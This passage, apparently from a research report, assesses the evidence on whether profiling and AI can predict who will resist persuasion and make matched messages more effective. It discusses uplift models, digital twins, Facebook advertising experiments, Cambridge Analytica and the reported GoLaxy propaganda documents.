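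The correlations in the table may be too low, because they compare the estimates with questionnaires, which also contain errors. For example, Kosinski's estimates of openness from likes correlate with the questionnaire at 0.43. If the questionnaire's retest correlation of 0.50 reflects only random error, the questionnaire itself correlates with true openness at about √0.50, or 0.71. The estimates would then correlate with true openness at 0.43 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.61.

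In a more direct comparison, *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had two LLM judges rate, from 1 to 5, how well other LLMs adapted their conversation to a user's personality. Telling a system the user's trait raised its rating by 1.18 points, and letting it infer the trait from the conversation raised it by about 0.47, again roughly 40% of the gain. The systems adapted well to extraverted users but hardly at all to introverted, emotionally stable or closed ones, even when they knew the trait. This suggests that reserved people give a system less to adapt to, though the ratings don't show that anyone was easier to persuade.

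### Why a trait is not the same as resistance

In the example, the campaign's chosen trait reliably changed the effect of the message, an advantage real campaigns lack. Suppose the trait correlates at only 0.2 with resistance to the message. If the inferred score correlates with the trait at 0.4 and contains no other information about resistance, it will correlate with resistance at 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The campaign would then get 8% of the benefit of knowing who will resist.

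Such a weak link would not be surprising. Nai and colleagues found mostly weak or absent relations between personality and persuasion, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that broad traits predict people's specific choices poorly. It recommends measures tied to the behaviour one wants to predict.

A system could infer a person's opinion on the issue instead of their personality. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that an LLM can infer political preferences from a single tweet. But an opinion doesn't show how firmly somebody holds it, or why. One opponent of a wind farm may dislike the look of turbines, while another may have lost money to the developer. A profile that records both as "against" leaves out their reasons, which a persuader would most need to know, though a long chat history might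 contain them. To learn which data indicate resistance, a system would also need records of how people responded to attempts to persuade them, which likes and personality tests don't provide.

### GoLaxy

Interest in profiling for political influence continued after Cambridge Analytica. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, which he analysed with the political scientist Brett Benson. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that the documents describe collecting millions of data points from social media, building psychological profiles, and using generative AI to run fake personas designed around individual targets. According to Lawfare, the documents call this a "Smart Propaganda System" and cover operations aimed at Hong Kong's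 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election.

The Americans in the files are mostly prominent people. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders, and appeared to be tracking thousands of right-wing influencers. The Record describes all 117 members as Republicans, but Defense One does not. Such people are unusually easy to profile because they speak and write in public for a living, so the files are poor evidence that GoLaxy could profile an ordinary voter.

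GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not independently verify the documents, which were not yet public (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Goldstein and Benson have since released them in *The GoLaxy Documents*. They also saw pages disappear from the company's website after The New York Times asked it for comment. The removals suggest that GoLaxy had something it preferred not to discuss, but they don't confirm what its system could do.

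In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), Goldstein said that the ability "to tailor messaging down to the individual" was new. A company's internal files are better evidence of what it wanted to build than of how well it worked, since firms tend to overstate how good their own products are. The Record gives no figures for how accurate the profiles were or how many people changed their minds.

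## Predicting who will change their mind

To find the people who will resist, a persuader has to predict how a particular message will affect each person, and even a perfect profile only describes what that person is like. The effect is harder to predict than a trait or an opinion because nobody can check a predicted effect for any one person.

### An effect that nobody can observe

A pollster can check a prediction that a voter opposes a new tax by asking her, but can't directly check a prediction of how much a leaflet will change her view. Suppose a campaign sends her a leaflet in favour of the tax, and she then rates her support at 60 out of 100. The leaflet's effect is 60 minus the rating she would have given without it, which can't be observed because she did receive the leaflet.

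Statisticians write Y(1) for her answer if she gets the leaflet and Y(0) for her answer if she doesn't. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). What they can estimate is its average over similar people:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for what the persuader knows about people, x is one profile, and E means the average. If x is "woman over 60 who rents her home", τ(x) is the leaflet's average effect on these women. A campaign that randomly chooses who gets the leaflet can estimate τ(x) by comparing the women who got it with those who didn't. Adding details to the profile brings it closer to describing one real person, but it also leaves fewer people to compare, and no comparison is possible when only one person fits.

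A model can be very good at predicting people's opinions after they read a leaflet but useless for predicting the leaflet's effect on them. If most people's opinions barely move, a model that predicts everyone will give the same answer after the leaflet as before will be nearly right about almost everyone. But it will also predict that the leaflet has no effect on anyone, including the few people whose minds it changed.

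Differences in how people respond to a message also take far more data to detect than the average effect does. Suppose 1,000 people take part in an experiment, half of them get the message, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average effect, a measure of its likely error, is 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.6 points. If the researchers compare the effect on men with the effect on women, with equal numbers of each, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points. Bringing it back down to 1.6 points takes four times as many people. If the difference is also only half as large as the average effect, detecting it equally clearly takes 16 times as many people.

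### Uplift modelling

Marketers and political campaigns estimate τ(x) with uplift models, which predict how much a treatment will change each person. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. *Randomise.* Record what is known about each person, choose by lot who gets the message, and measure the same outcome for everybody afterwards.
2. *Fit.* In the simplest version, train one model to predict the outcome among people who got the message and another to predict it among people who didn't. Run both on the same profile and subtract: estimated τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two predictions. Other methods search the data directly for the characteristics that separate large effects from small ones.
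3. *Rank.* Sort people from the highest predicted effect to the lowest.
4. *Test on held-out people.* Take people from the experiment whose data played no part in the fitting, and divide them into, say, fifths by predicted effect. Within each fifth, compare those who got the message with those who didn't. If the model works, the measured effect will be larger in the top fifth than in the bottom one.

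Without the last step, chance patterns can look like discoveries. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested 14 moderators, which are characteristics that make an effect larger or smaller. If 14 moderators were useless and unrelated to each other, testing each at the usual 5% threshold, without correcting for the number of tests, would give about an even chance of finding at least one that looks real (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51). A flexible model with hundreds of details about each person tries far more combinations.

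When the outcome is yes or no, such as signing a petition, everybody belongs to one of four groups, which marketers often call persuadables, sure things, lost causes and sleeping dogs.

| Group | Signs without the message? | Signs with it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can be persuaded | No | Yes | +1 |
| People who would agree anyway | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| People who will not move | No | No | 0 |
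| People whom contact pushes away | Yes | No | −1 |

The term "resisters" covers people who will not change their minds and people whom contact pushes away, but it fits neither group exactly. Some people in the first group never opened the message, which is a different problem for a persuader than determined opposition. People in the second group were willing to sign until somebody asked them, so they are resisting the approach rather than the cause. Reactance could produce this pattern.

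An uplift score doesn't separate resisters, who won't agree even with the message, from people who would agree without it, because the message has no effect on either group. A persuader looking for resisters therefore also needs μ₀(x), the predicted agreement without the message, which should be low for resisters and high for people who would agree anyway.

Even a perfect experiment leaves the sizes of the groups uncertain. Suppose 40% of people sign without the message and 50% sign with it. The message might persuade 10% of people and push nobody away, or it might persuade 50%, push away 40%, and leave 10% refusing either way. Both fit the data, and so does everything in between. A more detailed profile can narrow the range, but it gives a single answer only if it predicts people's behaviour almost completely.

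Businesses mostly use uplift models to save money by not contacting people who are likely to resist. Someone who wants to persuade those people would have to start from the bottom of the model's ranking, where a low score shows that this message is likely to fail but not which other message would work.

### How much effects differ

Ranking people is worthwhile only if the message affects some of them much more than others. Many theories of persuasion predict that it will, and that a small average effect hides large effects on the right audience. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested this on an unusually large scale in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed representative samples of Americans either real advertisements from that year's presidential campaign or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo.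 They tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people.

On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across the experiments. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that average was not distinguishable from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people in battleground states and elsewhere. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, the only hint that matching the message to the audience mattered, but Republicans showed no such preference.

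Coppock and colleagues conclude that the effects of advertisements don't vary greatly from person to person, and the absolute differences between the groups they compared were small. But when they estimated each advertisement's effect on ratings separately by party and type of state, the effects had an SD of 0.15 points, three times the average effect, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were all the same. A campaign could therefore exploit some variation, but even a combination of advertisement and audience two SDs above the average would move a rating by only about a third of a point.

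The experiments also provide little evidence about differences between members of the same party. Coppock and colleagues chose many short surveys over a few long ones, so they did not measure personality, need for cognition or interest in politics. And the candidates were so well known by the autumn of 2016 that one more advertisement may have had little effect on anyone.

A larger archive comes from Swayable, a technology company that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns hired to test their advertisements before broadcasting them. Its 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections cover 617 advertisements. The archive includes every experiment of this kind that Swayable ran in those elections, so it doesn't leave out disappointing results.

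| Races | Average effect on vote choice | SD of true effects between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Below presidential level, 2018 | 2.3 pp | 1.5 pp |
| Below presidential level, 2020 | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

The SDs in the table exclude the random error in each experiment. They are small, but they average about half the size of the effects, so an advertisement could easily be 50% better or worse than the typical one. The advertisements' features, including tone, emotional appeal, choice of speaker and use of facts, explained very little of this variation, and features that went with larger effects in 2018 did not do so in 2020. This makes it hard to learn from past campaigns what will work in the next one. These findings concern differences between advertisements, however, and differences between people could be larger or more stable.

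No experiment of this kind can measure the full spread of individual effects. Suppose the control group's answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, and the message's effects have an SD of 5 points and are unrelated to people's starting positions. The SD in the group that got the message would be √(25² + 5²), or about 25.5 points, a difference that most experiments would miss. If the message instead moves opponents more than supporters, it pulls opinions together, and the SD can shrink even though the effects vary. When researchers find no moderators, people may respond alike, or they may differ in ways that nobody measured.

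### Talk2AI

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, looked for such differences in conversations with AI. Their Talk2AI project followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly chats in spring 2025. They assigned each person one topic for all four weeks (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) and one of four LLMs, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral.

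Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their own position, then chatted with the LLM for ten rounds. In the first three rounds, the website offered them ready-made replies that challenged the LLM, such as asking whether it was sure. After each chat, they used a slider up to 100 to rate how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human the LLM had seemed. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

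Most people stayed close to where they had started. The median week-to-week change in a rating was about 10 points, and people who were highly convinced of their arguments at first rarely became much less convinced. People's reports of having changed their views varied more.

Carrillo and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from 58 features, including age, education, personality, trust in LLMs and the emotional tone of the chats. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For opinion change it reached an R² of 0.34, meaning its predictions accounted for 34% of the variation in the ratings. R² was 0.44 for how human the LLM seemed, 0.26 for conviction and 0.24 for the split of the money.

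An R² of 0.34 is high for research on persuasion, but the predictions for individuals were still poor. The typical error was 25 points on the slider. Guessing the average for everyone would have given a typical error of about 31.

Trust in LLMs was the strongest predictor of reported opinion change. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or had a higher need for cognition also reported more change. The result for agreeableness conflicts with Nai and colleagues' finding, and Valli and Nai found no such link for need for cognition. Trust in the source is the most plausible of the four predictors, but it is the least useful for a general measure of resistance because trust in LLMs may not predict how people respond to a human persuader.

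The model predicts who will say that they changed, which may not be the same as who was persuaded. The ratings record how much people felt the conversation had changed them, and someone who trusts LLMs may be more likely to credit one with influence it didn't have. Carrillo and colleagues themselves advise against treating the rating as a direct measure of lasting change. Everyone also talked to an LLM about their assigned topic. Without a control group that had no such conversation, the data can't be used to estimate Y(0), so the model can't estimate τ(x).

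The score of 0.34 may also be too high. Carrillo and colleagues calculated it by five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four. Each participant supplied four conversations, and Carrillo and colleagues don't say whether they kept all four in the same part. If they didn't, the forest's prediction for a person in one week could draw on that person's answers from other weeks, linked by age, education and household size. A persuader meeting someone new wouldn't have those answers. The 58 features also included measures of text that people wrote after their conversations, which no one could use to choose a target beforehand.

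A second analysis, with a linear model, supports a lower figure. The measured features explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. When Carrillo and colleagues added a personal baseline for each participant, the share rose to 55%. So people differed consistently over the four weeks, and the questionnaires did not capture most of what made them differ. Some of that consistency may only reflect how people use a slider, because two people whose opinions change equally may report different numbers. If some of it reflects real differences in how much people change their minds, a record of how someone responded to earlier conversations should predict their response to the next one better than their personality does.

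The article's evidence supports the claim that some kinds of people are more likely than others to report being influenced by LLMs. This is weaker than the claim in its title, that LLMs can persuade "only" susceptible people.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

A persuader with no experimental data might ask an LLM to predict how the target would react. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, tested this with records from debate.org, a website where people read written debates and said which side they agreed with before and after. They gave LLMs each voter's demographic details and asked them to choose between "for", "against" and "undecided". On 751 votes about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, GPT-4 correctly named the voter's position after the debate 44% of the time, compared with 40% for crowdworkers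 and 33% for random guessing.

The task was to predict where voters ended up, which is easier than predicting whether they moved. GPT-4 correctly predicted voters' positions before the debate 43% of the time without seeing the debate, so its score for their final positions could come almost entirely from guessing where they started. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on voters' traits and their positions on other issues, predicted their initial positions much better than any of the LLMs (Rescala and colleagues give its accuracy as 58% in the text and 55% in a table). The LLMs in this test are now several generations old, but a newer one given only a voter's demographics would have just as little information to work with.

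LLMs do far better at predicting averages. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 received descriptions of imaginary participants, along with the messages and questions from each experiment, and predicted how these people would respond. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers with and without the message. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

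In a commentary on the later version of this work, published in *Nature*, Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out that GPT-4 ranked messages well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The correlations were also lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4, tested on several hundred published field experiments, picked the right outcome about 78% of the time but did worse on studies about gender or conducted outside the West.

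A persuader could use the model's predictions to choose among messages. The 0.85 figure across experiments shows that the model can distinguish strong messages from weak ones, but the correlation could be just as high even if the model could not predict which participants would respond.

Predicting who will change their mind means predicting an interaction between a message and a personal trait, where the message's effect depends on the trait. *The AI interviewer* cites Cui and colleagues' replication of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Some of those interactions may not have been between a message and a personal trait, but the lower rate is consistent with individual responses being harder to predict than average effects.

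### Digital twins

A digital twin is an LLM given a lot of information about one real person so that it can answer as that person would. An early project built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. It reported that the twins predicted people's answers to a standard American survey 85% as accurately as the people's own earlier answers did. Such results have attracted investment, including $100 million for one start-up.

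Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used digital twins of Americans who had spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from political attitudes to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins. They compared the answers on 164 outcomes, and included versions of the LLM that were given less information about each person.

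| What the LLM knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No LLM, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the twin answers 6 and the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale, the accuracy is 0.83. Most people's answers are fairly close together, so an LLM can score well by predicting a typical answer for everyone. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict which people will answer higher than others. The full twins had the highest correlation, but all the correlations were low. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence.

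The figure is much lower than the correlations from the interview project, partly because the two teams calculated them differently. For each person, the earlier team correlated the twin's answers with the person's own across many questions. A twin can score well on that measure by giving the answers most people would give. Peng and colleagues instead calculated the correlation for each question across many people, which tests whether the twins predict how people differ. A persuader trying to identify who will resist needs to predict those differences.

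Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether LLMs could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, and found that many models stayed close to a general expectation of how people score. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. A persuader relying on them would overestimate how much people from different groups differ, and might overlook disagreement within a group.

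In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) set out to predict how effective individuals would think a message was. Such predictions would be useful for writing health campaigns, but people can think a message is effective without changing their own views.

All of these tests ask a twin to predict a person's answers or ratings. Predicting how much a message will change that person's answer is even harder. The twin would have to answer once as if it had seen the message and once as if it hadn't, and the predicted effect would be the difference between the two answers. If the twin makes the same error both times, the errors cancel. Otherwise the prediction contains both errors, and the effect itself may be only a few points. More capable LLMs and better data may raise the correlation above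 0.20. Developers have already improved simulations by training a model on 2.9 million answers from past experiments, but the gain they report is in matching the distribution of a group's answers.

### What a weak prediction is worth

In an invented example with numbers that favour the persuader, a message moves people by 10 percentage points on average. The true individual effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of people move by between 5 and 15 points. An uplift model explains 10% of this variation.

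The SD of the model's predictions is then 5 × √0.10, or about 1.6 pp. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.75 SDs above the mean. The tenth of people with the highest predictions would therefore move by 10 + 1.75 × 1.6 = 12.8 pp on average, and the tenth with the lowest by 7.2 pp. The table also shows results for models that explain more of the variance, including the 34% that Carrillo and colleagues' model reached for reported change.

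| Variation explained | Top tenth by prediction | Bottom tenth by prediction | Share of the truly most resistant tenth found in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 pp | 10 pp | 10% |
| 10% | 12.8 pp | 7.2 pp | 22% |
| 34% | 15.1 pp | 4.9 pp | 38% |
| 100% | 18.8 pp | 1.2 pp | 100% |

Even the weak model would help a campaign that can contact only a tenth of the population. It raises the average effect from 10 to 12.8 pp, a gain of 28%, without any change to the message. But confirming that the model works would require a large sample. If people's answers have an SD of 25 points, the campaign would need about 12,500 held-out people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the top and bottom tenths. A company with millions of users could easily test that many people, but few academic laboratories could.

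The same model is poor at identifying resisters. Among 1,000 people, the 100 with the lowest predictions would include only 22 of the 100 most resistant. About 93 of the 100 people the model picked would still move towards the message, by about 7 points on average. If the persuader gave all 100 a special message designed for stubborn people, most of them would not have needed it, because the ordinary message would have moved them.

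## Matching a written message to a person's profile

If different people respond best to different messages, a persuader can choose which message to send each person, as well as whom to contact. Written messages such as advertisements and charity appeals are the simplest way to test this, because the text does not change in response to the reader.

Experiments on matched messages appear to disagree, largely because they compared those messages with different alternatives. One reports about 50% more purchases from advertisements that matched people's personalities, while another found that matching gave no advantage over a good generic message.

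### What a message can match

The simplest kind of matching is by group. A charity might write one appeal for young left-wing women and another for older religious men. Matching by personality usually relies on the Big Five traits. For example, a phone advertisement might promise extraverts a better party and introverts a quiet evening.

Messages can also match people's values. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT wrote several speeches in favour of action on climate change. One appealed to fairness and argued that the poorest communities suffer most, while another appealed to loyalty and to protecting the people and places we love. People differ in how much weight they give to five "moral foundations" when they judge right and wrong: fairness, loyalty, care, authority and purity.

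Matching by motive often uses regulatory focus, which is whether someone mainly pursues good outcomes or tries to prevent bad ones. To encourage exercise, a writer could promise the first kind of person more energy and warn the second kind about heart disease.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) gives two theoretical reasons to expect matching to work. People may think harder about a message that seems relevant to them, and they may trust a speaker who seems to belong to their own group. Thinking harder can also work against the persuader, since a careful reader is more likely to notice a weak argument.

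### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare a matched message with a mismatched one meant for a different kind of person, with a generic one, or with the best single message. The best single message is the available message with the largest average effect when everybody gets it.

In an invented example, a population has two groups of equal size. Message A moves the first group by 6 percentage points and the second by 2. Message B moves the first group by 3 points and the second by 6.

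| Strategy | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 6 pp | 2 pp | 4 pp |
| B for everyone (best single message) | 3 pp | 6 pp | 4.5 pp |
| Perfect matching | 6 pp | 6 pp | 6 pp |
| Matching that is right 65% of the time | 4.95 pp | 4.6 pp | 4.8 pp |
| Complete mismatching | 3 pp | 2 pp | 2.5 pp |

Perfect matching beats complete mismatching by 3.5 points, but it beats the best single message by only 1.5. An experiment that compares matched with mismatched messages therefore makes the benefit of matching look more than twice as large. Much of the 3.5-point difference comes from sending everyone the wrong message, which no sensible campaign would do deliberately.

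The measured advantage of matching over a generic message can be almost any size, depending on how persuasive the generic message is. If the generic message moved both groups by 3 points, perfect matching would double the effect to 6. If it moved both by 5.5 points, matching would add only half a point.

The best single message is the fairest comparison for judging what personal data are worth, because a persuader who knew nothing about individuals could still test several messages and send everyone the winner. The gain from matching is then

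E[max over m of τ_m(x)] − max over m of E[τ_m(x)]

Here τ_m(x) is the average effect of message m on people with profile x. The first term is the average effect across the population when each person gets the best message for their profile, and the second is the average effect when everyone gets the single message that works best overall. In the example, the terms are 6 and 4.5.

The gain from matching can't be negative, but it is positive only when the best message differs from one kind of person to another. If message B moved the first group by 7 points instead of 3, the two groups would still respond very differently to message A, but matching would add nothing because a persuader would send B to everyone.

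The matching also has to be accurate. If it is right 65% of the time, it achieves less than a fifth of the possible gain, and below about 57% it does worse than sending everyone message B. A persuader who knew how unreliable the profiles were could avoid that loss by ignoring them.

### Personality and Facebook advertisements

In an early experiment, reported in *Personalized Persuasion*, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five advertisements for one mobile phone, each aimed at a different Big Five trait, and asked 324 people to rate them. People rated an advertisement more favourably the better it fitted their own personality.

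Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, measured what people did. Facebook didn't let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers targeted likes instead. They used a database of people who had taken a personality test to pick likes typical of people at each end of a trait. For example, "Stargate" and "Computers" were typical of introverts, and "Making People Laugh" was typical of extraverts.

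Their first study advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Some advertisements were designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and both groups were shown each kind. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. People who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as people who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click.

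The second study advertised a crossword app to people with high or low openness. The ads reached 84,176 people, and 500 of them installed the app. Matching again appeared to help, as people were about 1.3 times as likely to install the app when the ad matched their openness.

Matz and colleagues did not calculate the gain over the best single advertisement, but their published counts are enough to calculate it. In the following figures, both audiences have equal weight.

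| Strategy | Purchases per 100,000 people (retailer) | Installations per 1,000 people (app) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched advertisement | 15.1 | 7.2 |
| Mismatched advertisement | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| Best single advertisement for everyone | 13.6 | 7.5 |

Matching advertisements to personality brought the retailer 55% more purchases than mismatching them, but only 11% more than showing everyone the advertisement for introverts, the best single one. Chance could explain the 11% gain, which comes entirely from the extraverted audience. In that audience, the extraverted advertisement produced 117 purchases and the introverted one 90, from about 800,000 people each.

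Matching had no advantage for the app. Although the two audiences responded differently, the advertisement written for people with low openness did better with both, so the company would have done best to show it to everyone.

Only the third study compared a tailored advertisement with a standard one. The company behind a bubble-shooting game was already targeting fans of similar games, who were rather introverted. Its usual advertisement promised "intense action", while the tailored one suggested a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The tailored version raised installations from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. Both versions went to the same kind of audience, so the tailored one may have done better partly because it would appeal more to anybody. Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that this does not fully explain the difference.

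Dean Eckles and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2018. Facebook's software tries to show each advertisement to the people in the advertiser's chosen audience who are most likely to respond, not to a random selection of them. Two advertisements aimed at extraverts could therefore reach different extraverts, and a difference in purchases might come from the people instead of the wording. Matz and colleagues had controlled for age, but Facebook's software can use far more than age to select people.

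According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), tests that compare several advertisements on advertising platforms still don't support causal conclusions the way randomised experiments do. They can help an advertiser who only wants to know which advertisement will perform best on the same platform with the same settings. The problem is more serious for the psychological claim that matching a message to someone's personality changes how they respond to it.

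### Cambridge Analytica

Psychological targeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes how its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the company's supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

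The UK Information Commissioner investigated Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data and reported to Parliament in 2020. The Commissioner found that the company's models predicted the traits of people in their training data with some success, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the methods and worried about the gap between what the company advertised and what it did. Simchon and colleagues connect Cambridge Analytica with the Vote Leave campaign, but the Commissioner found that the company was not involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

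A parliamentary committee concluded that relentless targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices is more invasive than obviously false information. This judgement is about how intrusive targeting is, so it could be right even if targeting changed very few votes.

Nobody can say how many votes the company changed, because it left no randomised comparison between voters who saw its messages and similar voters who did not. Simchon and colleagues think its claims were most likely exaggerated. The case is good evidence that a company could collect the data and sell the idea, but almost no evidence about whether psychological matching works.

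### Motives and policy advertisements

Academic evidence for matching is much more extensive. A 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives. Simchon and colleagues report its average effect as a correlation of 0.17. If half the people in an experiment get a matched message and half get a comparison message, this corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the two groups.

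An effect of that size would matter to any campaign. But a test can find a positive effect of matching even when one message works best for everyone, as happened with the crossword app. The average therefore supports the view that fit affects how people respond, but it doesn't show how much more a persuader would gain from matching than from sending everyone the best single message.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues first tested American policy advertisements and used machine learning to work out which advertisement should go to whom. They then ran another experiment that directly compared this targeting with sending everybody the best single advertisement and with choosing advertisements at random.

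Tappin and colleagues found that, when all the advertisements aimed to change the same attitude, targeting them to each person worked better than showing everyone the single best advertisement or choosing one at random. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they studied, and matching on more than one personal characteristic produced no further gain. Targeting helped less when they used it to choose which issue to raise with each person.

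The second experiment was essential because random error can make matching look better than it is. Suppose two messages work equally well on everyone, and a researcher estimates each message's effect in ten equally large groups, with a standard error of 5 points per estimate. Giving each group the message with the higher estimate in that group would appear to beat giving everyone the message with the higher overall estimate by about 1.9 points, although the true gain is zero.

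The study provides better evidence for step four of the claim than any of the personality experiments. Its results are also easy to reconcile with those of Coppock and colleagues. Matching can add little where effects barely differ between groups, but groups may differ more in their responses to messages about a policy than to messages about famous presidential candidates.

### Messages written by language models

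LLMs make matching more practical because they can do the work of writing a different message for every kind of person. In a 2024 article, Matz and colleagues reported seven studies with 1,788 people. In the first two, participants compared pairs of iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for people at opposite ends of a personality trait. More extraverted participants had a stronger preference for the extraverted version. The pattern was similar for openness and conscientiousness, but agreeableness made no detectable difference. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities did not remove the effects.

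Participants answered on a scale with one advertisement at each end. This measures which version they preferred, but not whether either made them want the phone. It also doesn't show whether the best advertisement differs from person to person, since introverts might also prefer the extraverted version, just less strongly.

Other kinds of matching had mixed results. For the climate speeches, matching worked for loyalty, fairness and authority but not for care or purity. Matching exercise messages to people's regulatory focus had no detectable advantage.

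Later studies in the series used a tougher measure, which was how much money people would spend. In one, 192 people saw several versions of an iPhone advertisement, one at a time. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for the phone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. But seeing several versions may have drawn their attention to the differences. In a preregistered study, 320 people saw only one version of the phone advertisement and one version of the climate speech. They again rated matched messages as more effective, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

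The final study was the only one to include generic advertisements. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they already knew, and ChatGPT wrote each of them advertisements for a trip to Rome and a pair of trainers. The researchers present the comparison with generic advertisements as further support for personalisation. They gave the model only each person's most extreme trait because in earlier trials, when given a fuller profile, it had listed the traits instead of combining them. Current models would probably do better, but the example shows that more data about a person need not produce a better message.

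Simchon and colleagues' first two experiments used ten real political advertisements from Facebook, which a language model had scored by how much they should appeal to people high in openness. Across both experiments, about 1,240 British participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was on a five-point scale and then took an openness test. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of distance between a person's openness and the advertisement's. Two further experiments used versions that LLMs had rewritten for high or low openness. The effect was 0.03 points with ChatGPT and a statistically non-significant 0.01 points with the older GPT-3.

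The article's summary describes the matched advertisements as more effective than "nonpersonalized" ones, but the experiments compared closer matches with poorer ones and included no generic advertisement. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, repeats this description, so its readers would think that matched advertisements were more effective than generic ones.

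If openness is normally distributed, people's openness differs from the average by only 0.8 standard deviations on average. The published effects therefore suggest that perfect matching would raise ratings by roughly 0.06 points with the real advertisements and 0.02 with the ChatGPT versions, compared with showing everyone an equally good advertisement pitched at average openness.

Simchon and colleagues accept that the effects are small but argue that they add up. They estimate that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They count people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale. They cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so the ratings are informative, but the estimate is not a count of votes gained.

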